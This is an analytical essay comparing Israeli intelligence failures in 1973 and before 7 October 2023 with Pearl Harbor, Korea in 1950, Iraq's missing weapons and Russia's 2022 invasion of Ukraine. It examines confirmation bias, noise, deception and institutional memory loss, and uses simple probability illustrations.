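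That night Zamir met the Mossad's best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, in London. Marwan, who had also warned of war in the spring, said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Israel's leaders believed him and began mobilising on the morning of 6 October. They decided against a pre-emptive air strike, chiefly because, on the account Chorev follows, they feared losing American support. Even that morning, the leaders of Military Intelligence had not abandoned the Conception. The attack came at two in the afternoon. Zeira later maintained that Marwan was a double agent, a claim the Mossad has always rejected.

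### The Agranat Commission

The commission published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed Military Intelligence for clinging to the Conception and for promising a warning that it could not guarantee. It recommended removing Zeira and Gedalia, along with Arieh Shalev, the head of research, and Yona Bandman, the head of the Egyptian branch. It also held Elazar responsible, and he resigned. It cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, but both left office within months.

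The commission wanted to end Military Intelligence's monopoly on the national estimate. It proposed that the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the regional commands develop their own analysis, and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. It also called for a more critical culture, and Military Intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit.

The Agranat Commission said relatively little about how analysts should have reasoned from evidence to estimate. Zeira and Shalev later took advantage of this gap to blame the collectors for failing to supply the decisive item. The commissioners also knew how events had turned out, which made every correct warning easy to pick out. The documents they examined are still strong evidence, because the summary of 5 October 1973 shows what the intelligence department believed before anyone knew the outcome.

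### Need for closure as an explanation

Need for closure is the wish for a firm answer and discomfort with leaving a question open. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, traced the 1973 surprise to a high need for closure among major figures in Israeli intelligence. They suggested that it led these men to "freeze" on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely and to ignore signs that it was imminent. This explanation goes further than confirmation bias, which everyone is thought to have to some degree, because it implies that other officers in the same posts, with the same reports, might have judged differently.

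The case rests mainly on evidence about Zeira and Bandman. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that an intelligence chief served commanders best by giving them clear, unambiguous estimates. He also guaranteed a warning that he could not be sure of giving. Colleagues remembered Bandman as a gifted analyst who resisted changes even to the wording of his drafts. Zeira's response to the Soviet evacuation is perhaps the best evidence about him. He recognised that the report of it did not fit his estimate, and he could have told the government that the estimate was now in doubt.

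A comparison with 1967 supports the idea that the person in charge made a difference. According to Brookings, Aharon Yariv, who then headed Military Intelligence, believed that Egypt was too deeply involved in Yemen's civil war to fight Israel. He changed his mind days before the war that June, partly because of how the Egyptian air force had deployed. But Egypt had openly moved its army into Sinai in May, so Yariv had stronger evidence than Zeira and no elaborate cover story to see through.

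Neither Zeira nor Bandman took the questionnaire that psychologists use to measure need for closure, so biographers infer the trait from the two men's behaviour, much of which the trait is meant to explain. Their colleagues' recollections date from after the war, when the colleagues knew who had been wrong and often had reason to distance themselves. Zeira was just as firm in May, when he turned out to be right, and no one then treated his firmness as a defect.

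Zeira's temperament also does not explain why Dayan and much of the government shared the belief that Egypt was deterred. American intelligence agencies thought war unlikely too, but they drew partly on Israeli assessments, so their agreement was not independent. Temperament may explain why Zeira did not express doubt when it mattered, but this had such large consequences because of the monopoly that the commission criticised.

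### Jericho Wall from its first versions to 2022

Hamas began to discuss a large attack after its war with Israel in 2014, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he took over the movement in Gaza in 2017. DW reports this from the Israeli army's February 2025 inquiry, which drew on captured documents and interrogations. Hamas meant to surprise the Gaza Division, the Israeli formation around the Strip, and to take hostages. Israeli intelligence later named the plan Jericho Wall.

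Accounts of when Israel first learned of Hamas's "Jericho Wall" plan depend largely on leaks. In July 2026 the Israeli broadcaster Kan reported some preliminary findings from the army's inquiry into the plan, led by retired Major General Roni Numa. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, information about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences arrived as early as 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the army drew up guidelines for studying the threat, but no significant operational work followed. Felesteen's longer account of the same broadcast, *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, mentions an update of the plan in 2019.

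The army's February 2025 inquiry, by contrast, found that Military Intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered using it. The two findings may refer to different versions of the plan. The investigators may also not have seen the older material by early 2025.

Military Intelligence obtained a much more detailed version in May 2022. Felesteen reports that the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis of it with maps and drawings, and that the heads of Southern Command, Military Intelligence and the Operations Directorate all saw the document. They did not know about the earlier versions, so they thought it was new. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, based on testimony to Numa's team, likewise reports that senior officers never learned that Israel had discovered the core of the plan in 2018. Its unnamed sources think that Southern Command might have asked for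 more troops if it had known. That is speculation after the event, but the missing history mattered because a plan that Hamas had kept improving for at least four years was more likely to be serious than a new one.

### Why the army thought the plan unrealistic

Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall treated it as a framework for building up Hamas's forces, according to Ynet. They thought it described what Hamas hoped to be able to do one day. They also believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel, and that the fortified border would stop a large assault above ground. The General Staff worried more about Gaza's estimated 15,000 rockets and put most of its intelligence effort there.

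The belief that Hamas would not use the plan was plausible. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who had turned Sinwar's ideas into a detailed blueprint, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza and bring down the movement. Sinwar and the military commander Mohammed Deif overruled him, and he lost his post. Israeli analysts had predicted the choice that Saad wanted, but had not allowed enough for the possibility that other Hamas leaders would make the decision.

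The army planned for a much smaller attack. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, drawing on the February 2025 inquiries, that Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 men at two points. Ynet's account of the testimony to Numa gives several dozen men at six to eight points. About 5,000 attackers crossed the border, some seventy times Zitun's figure, and they killed more than 1,160 people in a day.

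Some officers drew the right practical conclusion in 2022. Zitun describes a classified General Staff meeting on 27 July at which Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall, but nothing came of the order. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice that year and, without new intelligence, took no further measures. A Southern Command document of November 2022 spent one of its roughly sixty pages on the possibility of a large assault above ground, which it called a "raid".

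The plan also did not reach senior officers who needed it. Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023, after heading Military Intelligence and Southern Command. No officer told him about Jericho Wall when he visited Southern Command that month, and he first heard of it about two weeks after the attack. A leaked internal probe, described in Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, found that Major General Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division in October 2023, had never been briefed on it either and knew only the scenario of up to 70 attackers.

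### The warnings from Unit 8200

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, told her superiors that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. The army identifies her only by a Hebrew initial, which English reports give as V, W or Vav. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reproduces part of an email that she sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others in late September or early October 2023. She wrote that Hamas had forces that had practised the plan and could carry it out on order, and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper."

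A lieutenant colonel answered one of the NCO's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." In October 2026 Israel's High Court allowed the media to name the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* attributes nearly the same words to him. When the NCO contacted the division again at the end of September 2023, Amidror told her that a raid was unlikely and postponed discussing it until after Sukkot, the autumn festival that ended as Hamas attacked. The army released him from service in 2026.

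Her argument addressed the reason for the dismissal. If Jericho Wall was only an aspiration, Hamas would not yet have forces that could carry it out, so a unit practising its steps was evidence against that reading. Armies rehearse many things that they never do, but the exercise should still have raised even a sceptic's estimate of the threat somewhat, and watching Hamas more closely at once would have taken few resources.

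Changes in Hamas's equipment supported her. A review of the army's inquiries by retired Major General Sami Turgeman found that in the year before the attack Hamas had improved its means of hitting observation posts near the border and of breaching the barrier. Hamas needed these improvements for Jericho Wall but not for a general build-up of its forces. The February 2025 inquiries counted at least ten warning signs over two years. If, for illustration, each sign was one and a half times as likely when Hamas was preparing an invasion as when it was not, ten such independent signs would raise the estimated probability of an invasion plan in preparation from 1% to about 37%. The real signs overlapped, so the true figure would be lower, but officers who explained each one away separately would have kept their estimate at 1%.

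According to one of the army's February 2025 inquiries, quoted by Zitun, nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the event in advance. That is hard to reconcile with the emails. The finding may mean that nobody knew the date, which the NCO did not claim to know. Fabian reports in *IDF chief says military learning from disaster* that in October 2026 the army gave the NCO a certificate of appreciation for her warnings. Hanauer and Connell write that many junior analysts and border observers warned of a large attack. According to testimony to Numa's team, two or three people in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

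Southern Command began to follow the plan more seriously only in the last months before the attack. It also set up red teams, groups assigned to challenge accepted assumptions, to reconsider whether Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was a pragmatist who did not want escalation.

### Reassuring readings on the last night

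On the evening of 6 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed preparations to launch rockets and saw Hamas fighters disappearing into tunnels. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, passed information to Military Intelligence by WhatsApp, but it did not reach the right people with any urgency. According to the leaked probe, Binder heard of the unusual activity at 2:30 a.m., five hours after the first signs. He ordered up two drones, but one malfunctioned and the other took off too late. He also called a General Staff assessment for 8:30 a.m., by which time the attack had been under way for about two hours.

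Finkelman, by then head of Southern Command, took part in a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. At the July 2022 meeting he had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if Israel thought Hamas had gone on alert because it feared an Israeli attack. According to reporting by the journalist Ronen Bergman, which Zitun repeats, Finkelman settled on these same two explanations that night. If the report is right, he made a mistake that he had himself identified fourteen months earlier. Nothing in the account suggests that any of his colleagues reminded him of it.

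Both explanations were plausible, since Hamas had trained often and did sometimes go on alert in fear of Israel. They fit that night's evidence about as well as an attack did, so the officers' conclusion depended on how likely they had thought an attack was beforehand. If they had thought one practically impossible, the other explanations would have seemed much more likely. Even so, moving troops and aircraft for a few hours would have taken little effort compared with the size of the loss it guarded against. Binder argues that a full assessment during the night would not have changed the outcome.

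### What the inquiries have found

The army's inquiries of February 2025 described years of Hamas deception and a deeply rooted belief that nobody had systematically challenged. They found no negligence by intelligence officers and assigned no personal responsibility. Turgeman's team reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to its official summary, quoted by JNS, the cause was not a lack of information, and direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had treated it properly. Ynet reports that the team gave its worst grade to five of the inquiries, including the one into the night before the attack, and listed neglect of Jericho Wall among six main causes.

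The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reports that the team also found nobody had properly investigated how the army handled the plan. According to All Israel News, which summarises other Israeli media, leaked versions of the team's report describe a "black hole" in the record from August 2022 onwards. Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, therefore appointed Numa in December 2025.

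Numa has not published his findings. In recorded remarks translated by Israel National News, he said he was investigating why the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans "that were placed at our doorstep". He also criticised people who had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Kan, reporting on his emerging conclusions, said that the problem lay in interpretation and that the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted under three chiefs of staff.

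On 5 October 2026 Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had helped to lead the army's earlier inquiries, complained that ten months had passed without a report. According to Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*, he alleged that the army was holding the report back because it criticised Gadi Eisenkot, now an opposition politician, and Eyal Zamir himself. When the first version arrived, Eisenkot was chief of staff and Zamir headed Southern Command. Solomon offered no documents to support his allegation. But Zamir did appoint the team, which is examining a period when he held a responsible post, and its mandate does not cover politicians.

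Hanauer and Connell put much of the blame on political decisions. They argue that civilian leaders gave priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and that officials moved intelligence resources away from Gaza accordingly. Zitun reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered such a shift three months before the attack. Ynet and its sister newspaper say that information about the plan reached Netanyahu in 2018. The Times of Israel's *ex-IDF chief Halevi says 'absolutely no internal betrayal' caused Oct. 7* notes Netanyahu's complaint that the security chiefs did not wake him the night before the attack despite the signs. Both complaints could be true, since a prime minister can set the wrong priorities for years and also miss a last-minute warning because nobody calls him.

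People on the Israeli far right, including Netanyahu's son Yair, have claimed that members of the security establishment knew of the attack and let it happen. Halevi rejected this in November 2026, pointing out that it would have needed a large network and that nobody had found a collaborator in three years. Netanyahu has also publicly rejected the charge of betrayal, but he opposes a state commission because the president of the Supreme Court would choose its members. JNS's *Oct. 7 was 'preventable failure,' but there was 'absolutely no betrayal'* reports that the High Court has given the government until 15 January 2027 to say how it intends to investigate.

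### Bias and the other causes in the two cases

The clearest evidence of biased reading comes from people who had seen the contrary reports. On 5 October 1973, Military Intelligence described Egypt's offensive preparations but called war improbable because of what it already believed about Egypt. In 2023, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer was told that Hamas had practised its attack plan and, according to The Jerusalem Post, replied that the scenario was imaginary. In both years a more junior person, Siman-Tov in 1973 and an NCO in 2023, read much the same evidence the other way. Noise alone does not explain this difference, but it would also matter how often, if ever, the two had raised false alarms before.

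Zeira did not see Siman-Tov's memoranda and Halevi did not see Jericho Wall, so neither man can have dismissed those documents out of bias. The officers who considered the Jericho Wall plan in 2022 without knowing of the 2018 and 2019 versions may have judged it reasonably on the incomplete evidence they had. This loss of institutional memory seems to have been much worse in 2023, when the relevant information had accumulated over six or seven years and several changes of command, whereas in 1973 the same few men dealt with both the spring alarm and the autumn build-up.

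In both cases, deception contributed to the surprise by reinforcing what the Israelis already expected. Egypt presented its preparations for attack as an exercise. Hamas used protests at the border as cover for planting explosives. It also stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, which Israelis took as a sign of restraint. Staying out made as much sense for a group preparing an invasion as for one that wanted quiet, so it should not have reassured anyone.

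The shift of resources to other fronts probably deprived Israel of further information about Hamas, and perhaps of the date of the attack. It does not explain how Israel handled the Hamas plan it already had. Hezbollah was far better armed than Hamas, and a staff that gives most of its attention to the stronger enemy is not necessarily biased. Halevi said in 2026 that Israel put Iran and Hezbollah ahead of Hamas "because we did not know" that Hamas intended an operation on such a scale. The priorities therefore depended partly on the estimate of Hamas's intentions, and with fewer people watching Gaza, Israel was less likely to find evidence against that estimate.

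Israel's leaders came closer to escaping surprise in 1973 than in 2023. They had put the regular forces on full alert the day before the 1973 attack and were calling up reserves when it began, whereas in 2023 nobody discussed a call-up. In 1973, one strong report from Marwan, a trusted source, overcame the Conception within hours. The officers of 2023 had no comparable source, and their best evidence was a document that gave no date.

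The prevailing belief may partly explain why officers failed to pass documents on. Gedalia held back two memoranda because they contradicted headquarters, and an officer who regards an invasion plan as a fantasy has little reason to include it in a new chief of staff's first briefing. But the officer may instead have forgotten the plan or assumed that Halevi knew about it. Distribution lists and briefing notes from 2018 to 2023 could help show which explanation is right, and Numa's team is most likely to have them.

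## Four comparison cases: Pearl Harbor, Korea, Iraq and Ukraine

Biased reading, deception, lost documents and overconfident chiefs all contributed to Israel's two surprises, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Other cases separate these causes a little better. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the main alternative explanation to bias is noise, and in Korea in 1950 it is the influence of a famous commander. In 2002 American analysts made the opposite error and believed in Iraqi weapons that did not exist. In early 2022 several governments watched the same Russian army and disagreed about what it would do.

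### Pearl Harbor and the case for noise

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, killing about 2,400 Americans. Washington had expected Japan to start a war within days. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, known as MAGIC once decoded, and on 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning. The warning listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

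Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) became the standard account of why the attack on Pearl Harbor came as a surprise. Working largely from the 39 volumes published by a congressional inquiry, she concluded that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. She argued that the relevant signals lay among a far larger number of irrelevant ones, many of them about the war in Europe. Each relevant signal was open to several readings before the attack and became easy to pick out only afterwards.

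In one of the best-known signals, a message of 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The Americans had translated it by 9 October. Although the message now reads like a bombing plan, officers at the time thought that the Japanese might simply want shorter reports, and they knew that Japan was also collecting information on ships in other ports.

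Washington's main expectation, an attack in the south, was also correct, as Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Most signs of approaching war were therefore just as likely whether Japan meant to strike only in the south or in Hawaii as well. However clearly they pointed to war, they had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether Japan would attack Hawaii, the question that mattered to the fleet.

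Wohlstetter saw other problems besides noise. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, she noted that no single person or agency ever had all the signals at once. The few senior people who saw MAGIC saw it only briefly, and each assumed the others would interpret it the same way. The services had already gone on alert in June, July and October that year, and nothing had followed. Wohlstetter also gives examples of people paying attention to signals that supported what they already expected of Japan, so her account includes confirmation bias as one difficulty among several.

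Kirkpatrick, writing in the early 1960s, admired the book but thought its conclusions too gloomy. In 1941 the United States had no organisation for systematic analysis and no unified national estimate, and he argued that post-war reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. The surprises of later decades suggest that he expected too much from reorganisation, but he was right that some of the trouble in 1941 was administrative. Admiral Husband Kimmel and Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded in Hawaii, were not on the regular distribution list for MAGIC and did not see most of it.

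Other critics doubt that the signals existed. The historian David Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor*, argues that no intercept available beforehand mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the real failure was in collection. Ariel Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, compares Pearl Harbor with Midway six months later. By then the US Navy could read enough of Japan's naval code to identify the target, and the American carriers were waiting. The same navy, with much the same habits of thought, avoided surprise once it had good evidence. This is a serious objection to Wohlstetter's opening claim, but it weakens the bias explanation even more than the noise explanation.

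Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, objects that writers in this tradition concentrate on how people perceive a threat and neglect what happens between perceiving it and responding. Events in Hawaii fit his point well. Short received a warning in late November but took the main danger to be sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them an easy target from the air. Ben-Zvi is more critical of the rival school, which holds that Roosevelt deliberately provoked the attack. He argues that its proponents greatly overestimate how well leaders can plan and manipulate events.

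### Chinese prisoners in Korea

Noise explains much less of what happened in Korea nine years later, because the Americans had captured Chinese soldiers. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur were driving a beaten North Korean army towards the Yalu River, the border with China. MacArthur ran the war from his Far East Command in Tokyo, where Major General Charles Willoughby was his head of intelligence. On 3 October the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea.

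The command's intelligence summary of 14 October classed such threats as probably "diplomatic blackmail", but also counted 24 Chinese divisions at crossing points along the Yalu. The next day, on Wake Island, President Truman asked MacArthur about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur replied, according to the American notes of the meeting, adding that only 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese could get across the river. He later disputed the notes and said that he had been speculating on a political question. *The Big Question*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war, calculates that by then about 120,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed, were crossing or were on their way to the crossings.

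South Korean troops captured the first Chinese prisoner on 25 October. He spoke neither Korean nor Japanese, and his story seemed credible. Intelligence officers questioned the early prisoners intensively and gave three of them lie-detector tests. The prisoners reported large Chinese forces. On 27 October Willoughby's staff commented that this information was "based on PW reports and is unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted".

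A prisoner may lie or exaggerate, but even an unconfirmed account deserved some weight. Later prisoners from other units, questioned separately, were a form of confirmation. Rose (2001) recounts in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* that Willoughby flew to Korea on 30 October, questioned 16 prisoners himself and pronounced them "stragglers".

The estimates rose after Chinese troops mauled an American cavalry regiment at the beginning of November, but they remained far too low.

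| Date in 1950 | Far East Command's estimate of Chinese troops in Korea | The US Army's later reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | 16,500 in contact, possibly 34,000 in all | At least 180,000 |
| 8 November | 76,800 | More than 180,000, with others still arriving |
| 24 November | 44,851 to 70,051 | About 300,000 |

The prisoners show roughly how much of this error came from discounting evidence and how much from lacking it. By 23 November the Eighth Army, the larger of the two American-led forces in Korea, held 96 prisoners from six Chinese armies. A Chinese army normally had three divisions of about 10,000 men. If the staff had assumed that all six armies were there in full, it would have estimated 18 divisions and 180,000 men. The Department of the Army in Washington assumed only 6,300 men per division, which would still have given a total of about 113,000.

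The remaining 120,000 Chinese belonged to 12 divisions that entered Korea in the first half of November. They marched at night, hid by day and were not detected from the air. Almost the only sign of them was two deserters, whom American marines picked up on 23 November. The command's highest estimate on the eve of its offensive was about 230,000 too low. Very roughly, half of that shortfall came from Chinese concealment and half from the command's refusal to take the prisoners' evidence at face value.

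The Chinese had also made that evidence harder to read by code-naming each army a "unit" and each division a "battalion". When prisoners explained that the 54th Unit was a whole army, the Eighth Army's intelligence staff took it for a small part of one. Willoughby defended this kind of reading, telling a worried general in November that the identified divisions might be present only in part. He told another that probably only one battalion of volunteers from each division had come. Even for 12 divisions, that would have meant perhaps 10,000 men, fewer than his own summaries had accepted since 3 November.

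The intelligence also contained noise, such as false reports in August and September that Chinese armies had already crossed the Yalu. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, finds that the best warnings came from the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, and that American analysts had understandable reasons for discounting them. The Nationalists wanted Washington to fear the Communists, and some of what they supplied looked like the Far East Command's own information coming back to it. But Cohen concludes that analysts had enough data for an accurate assessment, and not so much that it would confuse them.

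After about 6 November the Chinese broke contact and disappeared into the hills. Their commander, Peng Dehuai, later said he had wanted to appear weak and lure the Americans forward. Concern in the Eighth Army's daily reports faded from about 10 November, although an enemy preparing an ambush would withdraw just as a beaten one would. Intercepted communications were more informative. They included an order for 30,000 maps of Korea for the Chinese forces in Manchuria, which American military intelligence reckoned was enough for 30 divisions. By late November, 30 Chinese infantry divisions were in Korea. MacArthur began his final offensive on 24 November. Within days the Chinese struck, and over the next two months his forces retreated some 200 miles.

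### Whether Willoughby misjudged the evidence or shaped it

MacArthur's critics have long said that Willoughby gave him the intelligence he wanted. The Diplomat's *Is This the Worst Intelligence Chief in the US Army's History?* (2019) quotes Lieutenant Colonel John Chiles, who said that Willoughby "falsified the intelligence reports" and should have gone to jail. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* also accuses him of doctoring intelligence. After the disaster, Willoughby attacked his critics in an article. According to the press report *Willoughby Hits Korea News Bias*, the journalist Hanson Baldwin replied that the article was as inaccurate as some of Willoughby's intelligence reports had been.

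Chiles had worked in MacArthur's headquarters until the summer of 1950, then became operations officer of X Corps, the other American-led force in Korea. He was well placed to judge Willoughby's character, but he did not work in the intelligence section that autumn. He was more careful in the historian D. Clayton James's *General John H. Chiles Oral History Interview* (1977), where he says that Willoughby "manufactured" the intelligence he wanted MacArthur to hear, then adds, "I don't think I could prove it."

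Proving that Willoughby shaped his estimates to please MacArthur would require evidence that he believed one thing and wrote another. The conversations that the US Army's historian collected suggest that he believed what he wrote. In early September Willoughby told a general passing through Tokyo that the Chinese were sensible and would stay out, and he was still playing down their numbers to colleagues in November. These men all served under MacArthur, so he may have been guarded with them. But he was at least as dismissive of the threat in these conversations as in his written estimates. The same history suggests that MacArthur may have been somewhat more worried about a massive intervention than Willoughby was. If so, the commander's wishes cannot fully explain the estimates.

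The CIA's analysts are a better test of assimilation because they did not work for MacArthur and did not need to please him. Rose shows that they explained away the same reports in steps. In early October they held that China could intervene but would not. In mid-October, after further reports of troop movements, they accepted that Chinese soldiers had entered Korea but denied that China would join the war on a large scale. By 20 October they had decided that the soldiers were there to protect hydroelectric plants along the Yalu. On 24 November, the day MacArthur attacked, a National Intelligence Estimate still reported no indication of a coming Chinese offensive. At each step the analysts assimilated a new fact without changing their conclusion.

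Officials in Washington relied on MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo for most of their basic information about the war, but they had their own reasons for optimism. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought China would intervene in force only if the Soviet Union wanted a world war, while MacArthur's headquarters thought American air power would destroy any Chinese army that tried. MacArthur rejected the theory about the power plants, and in November the CIA and the Joint Chiefs put Chinese strength in Korea even lower than his headquarters did. Edmund Clubb, who headed the State Department's China office, concluded in early November that a large intervention was likely, partly because of the way Beijing was preparing its own people for war. The evidence available in Washington therefore allowed a correct reading, and most officials there missed it independently of MacArthur.

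Cohen argues that blaming either general alone oversimplifies the failure. He thinks the more serious mistake was misjudging how the Chinese fought. Interrogations of North Korean prisoners had shown that bombing cut some divisions' supplies from more than 200 tons a day to as little as a tenth of that. Willoughby's staff reasonably concluded that air power worked against the North Koreans, but then assumed that the Chinese were a more numerous, worse-equipped version of the same army. In fact the Chinese needed fewer supplies, moved on foot and attacked at close quarters in the dark. They had no radios below regimental level for the Americans to overhear.

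*Intelligence Failure?* (Papagni, 2020), a monograph by an American army officer, puts more weight on the commander and argues that MacArthur had built a headquarters whose staff could not question his assumptions. The best evidence of his influence comes from the commands below him. When Lieutenant General Walton Walker pulled back a division of his Eighth Army on 1 November because of the Chinese attacks, MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo telephoned to ask why. The US Army's history concludes that Walker's staff and X Corps could hardly avoid being influenced by the view in Tokyo. But one subordinate, Major General Oliver Smith, did resist. He deliberately slowed his marine division's advance and secured the road behind it, much to his corps commander's dissatisfaction.

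### Iraq: missing weapons taken for hidden ones

The error over Iraq was the opposite of the one in Korea, where analysts rejected evidence of something that was there. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They produced the estimate in about three weeks, after senators asked for one before voting on war. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991.

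Analysts had good reason to start by assuming that Iraq probably had weapons programmes and would hide them, because they had underestimated Saddam Hussein twice before. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much further advanced than Western intelligence had thought. In 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for years.

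US intelligence analysts interpreted the lack of evidence of banned weapons in Iraq as a sign of how well Saddam Hussein was hiding them. The journalist James Risen reports in *State of War* (2006) that the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask the scientists about their work. All of the relatives said that the programmes had ended. According to Risen, CIA officers decided that the scientists were lying, and the agency did not pass the reports on to policymakers. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles, but this did not change the analysts' belief that Iraq had them.

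A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, though weak evidence if the suspect is good at hiding things. Suppose analysts put the chance that Iraq had weapons at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that a round of inspections would find nothing half the time if there were weapons and every time if there were none. A round that finds nothing then halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A second, independent round that finds nothing lowers the probability to 69%. Analysts who think that Iraq could hide anything from anyone will stay at 90% however many inspections find nothing.

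The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), found that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It blamed groupthink, a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes. It also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainty forward. This is a version of the double counting that Rabin and Schrag describe.

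In March 2005, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements. It found that much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American officers could not question themselves. For chemical weapons, analysts relied heavily on satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that they associated with moving such weapons but that also had innocent uses. They saw more activity at suspect sites in 2002, partly because the satellites were photographing those sites more often.

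The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that the evidence showed Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The CIA thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were parts for uranium centrifuges, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for rockets. The experts were right about the tubes, but their department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though the tubes were important evidence for that conclusion.

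Both inquiries looked for political pressure and reported no evidence that officials had made analysts change their judgements, but the Silberman-Robb commission accepted that the atmosphere discouraged doubt. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), Jervis likewise gives politics only a secondary role. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons, although their governments did not want to hear it. He thinks the political climate may have made the Americans more certain than they should have been.

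Jervis also thinks both inquiries wrongly assumed that good analysis would have produced the right answer. Given Iraq's record and its obstruction of inspectors, the belief that it had weapons of mass destruction was more plausible than any alternative analysts could have offered. Saddam had destroyed his weapons but acted as though he had something to hide, apparently in part because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. Few people outside Iraq considered that possibility. Jervis thinks better reasoning would have made the agencies much less confident but probably would not have changed their conclusion.

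Jervis still finds serious faults in the analysts' work. They thought the individual reports supported their conclusion, when much of their confidence came from the conclusion's plausibility, which made ambiguous reports look like confirmation. They should have recognised this and told their readers. Jervis doubts that a less confident estimate would have prevented the war, since the Bush administration had its own reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

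### Ukraine: one army, several estimates

By mid-February 2022 Russia had gathered around 150,000 troops near Ukraine's borders, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of them. The American and British governments had been warning of a large invasion for months. In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell the Russians that the United States knew what they were preparing. Russia invaded on 24 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv that day and had to leave by road.

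The French had seen the troops too. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would come at a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of French military intelligence, General Éric Vidaud, left his post soon afterwards. In late January Kahl had said publicly that he believed Moscow had not yet decided whether to attack.

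Russia's build-up, like Egypt's in 1973, did not by itself show whether an attack would follow. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so a second concentration could well have been another attempt to extract concessions. The French judged Russia's intentions by what a sensible leader would do. They correctly expected the war to be enormously costly, but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin did too.

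The Americans made nearly the reverse mistake. They were right that Putin would attack, but many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days. Analysts who correctly expected the Ukrainians to fight hard had more reason to think that Putin was bluffing than those who expected a quick Russian victory, so their better estimate of the fighting could contribute to their misjudging his intentions.

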